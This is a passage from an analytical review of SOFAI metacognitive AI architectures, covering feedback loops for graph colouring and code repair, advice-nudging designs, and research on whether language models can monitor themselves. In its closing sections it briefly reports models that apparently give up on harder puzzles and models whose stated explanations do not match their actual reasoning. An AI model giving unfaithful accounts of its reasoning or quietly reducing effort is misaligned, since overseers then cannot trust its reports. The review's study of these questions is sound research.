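In the planning version, Plansformer gets one attempt. Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring*, let the module return a language model's mistakes to the model for correction before calling a conventional solver. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, then replaced the conventional solver with a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and called this version SOFAI-LM. Ganapini is not an author of either paper, but four of the 2025 paper's seven authors (Francesca Rossi, Keerthiram Murugesan, Murray Campbell and Lior Horesh) had written earlier SOFAI papers with her.

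One of their two tasks is graph colouring, in which a solver has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The loop works as follows:

1. The language model proposes a colouring.
2. The module calculates the share of links whose two ends have different colours. If the share is 1, it accepts the answer.
3. Otherwise it lists the conflicts and adds a small solved example made from the points involved.
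4. The language model tries again, up to 15 times in the longest runs.
5. If it still fails or stops improving, the module calls the reasoning model.

In the paper's example, the language model has to colour ten points using four colours, and it gives three linked points, h, i and j, the same colour. The feedback lists the three conflicts and shows how to colour those points correctly, and the model's second attempt succeeds. The printed feedback omits a fourth conflict, between f and i, which a working checker should have caught.

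The other task is to repair short programs from DebugBench, a collection of code with deliberately added bugs. The module submits each repair to LeetCode, a programming practice site, which runs it on hidden tests. If the repair fails, the feedback includes a test it failed and the correct output.

In the main experiments, the language model was IBM's Granite 3.3 8B with its reasoning mode switched off, and the reasoning model was DeepSeek R1 8B. On solvable graphs with 25 points, SOFAI-LM solved 42% and the reasoning model alone solved 2%. SOFAI-LM also repaired 70% of the Python programs and 73% of the C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model. SOFAI-LM was faster on average in all three cases. Most of the improvement came within the first five attempts.

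The comparison gives SOFAI-LM an advantage, however, because the reasoning model had one attempt and no feedback, while the language model had up to 15 attempts with an exact check after each. In the debugging task, the language model also saw correct outputs that the reasoning model did not see when working alone. A fairer test would have given the reasoning model the same feedback. The main models were also all small, at about 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest reasoning models.

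The most informative comparison used Granite in both roles. With its reasoning mode off and the feedback loop on, it repaired more programs within five attempts than in a single attempt with its reasoning mode on. For these tasks, feedback on errors helped a small model more than longer reasoning did. The reasoning model also seems to have added little to graph colouring, since the best version of the loop reached 42% in an experiment on feedback formats, the same as the full system.

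When the module calls the reasoning model, it can pass along the failed attempts. This helped with debugging but made results on graph colouring worse. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a nearly correct program needs only a local repair, whereas one wrong colour may mean starting again. Yan and colleagues similarly found that, with robots, starting the optimising solver from a failed path did not consistently save time and sometimes led it into the same dead end.

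### Answers that a program cannot check

Planning, graph colouring and debugging suit this method because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The feedback loop needs no new training, but somebody has to write a checker for each kind of problem, and no exact test exists for legal advice or an essay. The debugging experiments relied on tests that LeetCode already had, but a programmer with a new bug seldom has a complete set of tests.

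In the 2024 graph colouring paper, the checker could confirm that a colouring was correct but not that a graph had no solution. The system therefore accepted every "not solvable" answer from the language model without checking it, which Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. On unsolvable graphs with 50 points, the feedback loop raised the success rate from 3.85% to 53.85%. On solvable graphs with 30 or more points, the system solved none within the time limit. A program that always answered "not solvable" would have scored 100% on the unsolvable graphs and 0% on the solvable ones, so the improvement is poor evidence of better reasoning.

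Brodsky's interview with Rossi for IBM, *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, describes a plan to use the same loop more widely. Evaluators would compare a language model's answers with company policies or ethical standards and prompt it to improve any that seemed wrong. Rossi says "looping once or twice is often enough", but the interview reports no tests of such evaluators.

Repeated attempts could increase the risk that an unreliable evaluator accepts a wrong answer. Suppose it accepts 5% of wrong answers, and its errors are independent. If a model gives 15 wrong answers in a row, there is a 54% chance that the evaluator will accept at least one. An exact checker does not have this problem, because it never accepts a wrong answer.

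Rossi, Murugesan and Erik Miehling taught the method at the AAAI conference in January 2026, in a hands-on session listed on IBM Research's *SOFAI-LM* page. The experiments so far have covered only tasks with an automatic check. On other tasks, the module might have to go back to using the fast solver's confidence. *System Switch* (2026), a paper on fast and slow decision models, still describes SOFAI as working this way. But confidence may not be a good enough guide. In the robot experiments, Yan and colleagues considered using a confidence score to choose which failed paths to pass to the slow solver, but dropped the idea because the score was not a reliable enough sign that a path would work.

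## 2023 to 2026: human self-assessment and AI that knows its limits

In the grid and planning experiments, SOFAI's metacognitive module evaluated other programs' answers. In *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023) instead applied metacognition to the person using the AI. They proposed a system that advises people on decisions and times its advice to encourage fast thinking, slow thinking or self-assessment.

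### Three ways to offer advice

A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others. Putting fruit within easy reach in a cafeteria influences fast thinking, while a nutrition label encourages slow thinking. Ganapini and her co-authors add a kind of nudge that makes people consider their own abilities. When a phone offers to set a reminder, for example, its owner has to judge whether she would remember the task without one.

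The system can offer its advice in three ways:

- It shows a recommendation at once. The person has no time to form her own view, so she will probably stay close to the recommendation, an effect that psychologists call anchoring.
- It waits until she has decided, then shows its recommendation. If the two answers differ, she has to think slowly to choose between them.
- It waits until she has decided, then asks whether she wants a recommendation. It also tells her how confident it is and how well it has done in the past.

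When advice is optional, people have to accept or refuse it before they see it. They can't yet compare the machine's answer with their own, so they have to judge how confident they are in theirs and whether the machine is likely to do better. The authors treat this self-assessment as conscious and effortful, which leaves out the rapid, unconscious kind that the 2021 paper took from Proust.

The person is now in much the same position as SOFAI's module, which has a fast answer and must decide whether to get help. They also share a weakness, since someone who is confident in a wrong answer will turn the advice down, just as a wrong answer from the fast solver could pass the quick check in the 2021 design if its confidence was high.

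A controller chooses how to offer the advice. It considers the machine's confidence in its recommendation and whether the machine or the person has done better on similar problems. It can also leave the whole decision to one of them. The authors worked out this example for a setting that values good decisions, human learning and human agency, meaning people's control over their own choices:

| Machine's confidence | Machine has done better | Person has done better |
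|---|---|---|
| Low | Person decides, then sees the advice | Person decides alone |
| Medium | Person sees the advice at once | Person decides, then may ask for the advice |
| High | Machine decides alone | Person decides, then sees the advice |

When the machine is confident but has a poor record, or the reverse, the person decides first and then compares answers. This makes sense, because neither confidence nor record is then a good enough reason to follow the machine. The authors make advice optional only for people who have outperformed the machine, because they expect experts to judge their own abilities reliably. That reduces the risk from overconfidence, but it also means weaker decision makers never get to practise judging themselves, although human learning is one of the values the example is supposed to support.

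The paper's text and table give different rules for when the machine should show its advice at once. In the text, the machine should do so when it is highly confident and has the better record, but the table and a later passage let the machine decide alone in that case. The table is hard to reconcile with human agency because it discourages people from thinking for themselves when the machine is only moderately sure and gives them no say when it is very sure. The authors add, however, that designers could rule out decisions by the machine alone in risky settings, and could change the table if other values mattered more, such as speed in an emergency.

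Ganapini and colleagues tested none of this. They end with seven research questions, including whether AI advice has a strong anchoring effect, whether people accept such nudges, and whether the joint decisions are better than those of people or AI alone. They planned to measure learning by testing people on their own before and after they used the system, and to check agency by looking for cases in which people went against a nudge. Such cases would show that people can refuse the advice, but not that those who followed it had thought about it.

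### Why use a separate module?

In both the nudging system and SOFAI, a separate component chooses between kinds of thinking. Fabiano and colleagues defended this separation in their 2025 magazine article, partly by citing brain-imaging research indicating that metacognition is distinct from processes such as memory, perception and reasoning. This is weak support for a software design, especially one that does not try to imitate the brain. If people have separate machinery for metacognition, then that arrangement can work, but it may not be the best one for a computer.

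The engineering argument is better. If each solver controlled when to hand a problem over, it would need information about which other solvers were available, and engineers would have to update every solver whenever they added or removed one. With a central module, they would only have to update that module. The planning tests give a modest example, since the team could pair the same fast solver, Plansformer, with either of two slow planners, but they chose the solvers before each test and did not add or remove any while the system was running.

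Fabiano and colleagues also argue that large language models are hard to govern. Training them takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, and people still make important choices from outside the model, such as which prompting strategy to use. They therefore want a separate system that can evaluate the solver's answers independently. A model's size and the resources used to train it do not by themselves show that it cannot check its own work. A more direct reason for an outside check is that a model may repeat its original mistake when it reviews its answer.

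Even a separate module is only as independent as the evidence it uses. The grid module, unlike the planning validator, relied partly on the fast solver's own confidence.

### Overriding an impulse

Both 2025 papers suggest that metacognition could also help align AI with human values. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues give the example of someone tempted by a large piece of cake. System 1 produces the impulse to eat it, while System 2 contributes the knowledge that too much sugar is unhealthy. Metacognition can then override the impulse, so the person acts on a value that is not yet part of her automatic reactions.

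Fabiano and colleagues sketch how this might work in AI. A language model would act as the fast solver, and other solvers would supply information about values. That information could be explicit knowledge added to the model's prompt or data for training it further.

The cake example is only an analogy, and neither paper tests it. The grid comes closest to a test, since SOFAI broke fewer constraints there when its risk aversion was higher. But the researchers had placed those constraints at random, and SOFAI avoided them because it lost points for breaking them.

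The analogy also relies on a case in which slow thinking happens to favour the better choice. Someone whose first impulse is to tell the truth may think longer and come up with a profitable lie, and overriding the impulse would then make things worse. To align AI with human values, a metacognitive module would need criteria for which values should take priority, and SOFAI can get these only from the rewards, settings and solvers that people give it.

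### Other calls for AI that knows its limits

Other researchers have called for AI with metacognition, but they do not all want the same abilities. A system could choose how much effort to spend on a problem, predict its own errors, or tell the user that it is unsure and decline to answer. It may have one of these abilities without the others. For instance, a program could save its effort for long questions but be unable to predict which of its answers are wrong, while another could detect that an answer is probably wrong and still present it as fact.

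SOFAI mainly chooses effort, and it predicts errors only to help with that choice.

The closest proposal to SOFAI is the "metacognitive controller" in the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025). The team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, cites SOFAI as an attempt to build such a controller. The team's version would assess a request, select a method and check the result. It would need to detect when its possible answers conflict, and estimate how reliable its sources are and how much a task matters.

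Suppose a user asks about the environmental impact of replacing 10% of New York City's taxis with electric vehicles by 2030. The controller would identify the question as complex and dependent on many assumptions. It would look up current emissions, use a slow-reasoning language model to choose the assumptions, and run the calculation in a programming language. It might then compare the result with figures for similar cities and, if the estimate was very uncertain, point out the assumptions to the user.

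To choose the amount of effort, the team suggests maximising

$$\text{expected task utility} - \lambda \times \text{compute cost}$$

where λ depends on how critical the task is. As an invented example, suppose a slower method would add 3 points of utility and use 10 units of computing. If λ is 0.5, the computing costs 5 points and the slower method isn't worth using. For a more critical task, λ might be 0.2, which reduces the cost to 2 points and makes the slower method worthwhile. SOFAI's risk aversion setting has a similar effect, but it increases the penalty for mistakes instead of reducing the price of computing.

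SOFAI implements this trade-off and has been tested experimentally. It lacks the controller's initial assessment because a fast solver always runs first. It also cannot ask the user for clarification or point out doubtful assumptions.

The Behavioural Insights Team also describes evidence that more effort can make answers worse. In one study, language models predicted whether people would judge short financial statements to be positive, neutral or negative. Models prompted to think fast did better than models prompted to think slowly, because the people had also judged the statements quickly. SOFAI's design already allows for such cases.

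In another study, researchers trained a series of models ranging from intuitive to analytical. The analytical models were better at arithmetic and the intuitive ones at common-sense questions, and performance changed smoothly in between. A module like SOFAI's, which can only accept a fast answer or call a slow solver, may therefore miss a better setting between the two.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, ask for a much broader kind of self-knowledge. They want AI to recognise what it does not know, notice when a familiar strategy does not suit a new situation, and consider other points of view. One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. They also expect AI to fail less often if it has well-calibrated confidence and a model of itself that helps it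 anticipate mistakes.

A May 2025 preprint of the article by Johnson and colleagues does not cite SOFAI, although the two have much in common. The published version recommends controllers that choose between lower-level methods, checks triggered by low confidence, and offline periods in which a system replays its past work. SOFAI has simple versions of all three, including a reflection step that is a form of offline replay.

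But Johnson and colleagues are most interested in problems that SOFAI is badly equipped to handle. In some, the values at stake have no common scale, and in others nobody can list the possible outcomes. In another of their examples, Willa's children are arguing bitterly about money, and she advises them to compromise for the sake of their relationship. SOFAI's careful check could help her only if somebody had already decided how many points the relationship was worth. SOFAI also cannot consult somebody who knows more, as Daphne does.

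The article also takes a different approach to value alignment. People disagree about values and change them over time, so Johnson and colleagues would align AI with good ways of reasoning instead of a fixed set of "right" values. For instance, an AI might lean towards doing nothing if an action would be harmful according to any of several conflicting norms. Unlike the cake example, this doesn't require choosing one winning value in advance, though somebody still has to decide which norms count. The article is an opinion piece and does not test whether such reasoning would make AI safer.

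Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, focus on predicting errors and declining to answer. Language models can match experts in medical exams, but the researchers found significant gaps in the models' ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The models also had difficulty adjusting their confidence and noticing when a question lacked the information needed to answer it. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite this study to support their claim that AI still lacks abilities such as metacognition.

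SOFAI would solve only part of this problem. It could send a doubtful diagnosis to a slower method, but if the patient's notes leave out an essential test result, the slower method won't have it either. The useful response would be to ask for the test. SOFAI's planning version can end without a plan if it finds none good enough, but it has no way to tell the user what information is missing.

### Can a model monitor itself?

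SOFAI's separate module would be less useful if a language model could monitor itself, and Fabiano and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers hope to show that it can. In some of the systems they cite, a language model keeps a memory of past choices and reflects on them, or improves an answer over several rounds using outside sources. Other researchers regard language models as complex System 1 solvers whose answers need outside checks, which is how SOFAI uses them.

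Research from 2025 gives mixed results on whether models can choose how much effort to spend. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that OThink-R1, a method for switching between fast and slow thinking, cut redundant reasoning by 23% without reducing accuracy. The team also describes a study in which models had to move a stack of discs between pegs under strict rules. As the puzzles became harder, the models' effort rose and then fell, even though they had resources left. This looks like giving up, but the team notes other possible explanations, and newer models may behave differently.

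The Behavioural Insights Team reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in 2025, included a "router" that tried to switch between fast and slow models based on the user's query. This resembles ordinary algorithm selection more than SOFAI, whose module can also examine a fast answer before it decides. Like SOFAI, though, the router separates the choice of effort from the models that produce the answers. One critic compared the router to a "middle manager", and the team warns that a controller can waste resources by over-analysing every small request.

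There is some evidence that language models can detect what is happening inside them. In 2025, the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey injected "thoughts" into models by altering their neural networks. The models could at least sometimes detect and describe what he had injected, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Lindsey could check a model's report because he knew what he had injected. SOFAI's model of self, a log of past results, has no comparable information about what is happening inside the system.

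This is still far from reliable self-monitoring. A model could detect an injected thought but fail to detect that its answer to a medical question is wrong. Johnson and colleagues report that models can judge whether a step in an easier maths problem led in the right direction. They also cite research in which models' explanations did not match the reasoning behind their answers, even with prompts designed to encourage metacognition.

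Confidence ratings are easier to test, but they can be accurate on average and still be useless. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Its ratings are perfectly calibrated overall, but they would not help SOFAI decide which answers to send to a slow solver. For that, the ratings have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Even this would not guarantee that the model declines to answer when it should. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis of the kind of test behind the medical findings, treats several abilities as separate, including matching confidence to correctness, noticing that the right answer is missing from a list, and declining to answer. If they are separate, success at one is poor evidence of success at the others.

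Better self-monitoring would not necessarily make SOFAI's module redundant. A solver with more information about its own errors would help the module choose better, and an outside check would still be useful for errors the solver missed.

In their 2026 paper on "System 0", Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues discuss how AI shapes human thought by selecting and arranging information before people think about it. They warn of "Cognitive Colonization", in which a person unknowingly absorbs goals set by outsiders into her thinking. This would make it harder for her to judge her own thinking, which the 2023 nudge requires her to do.
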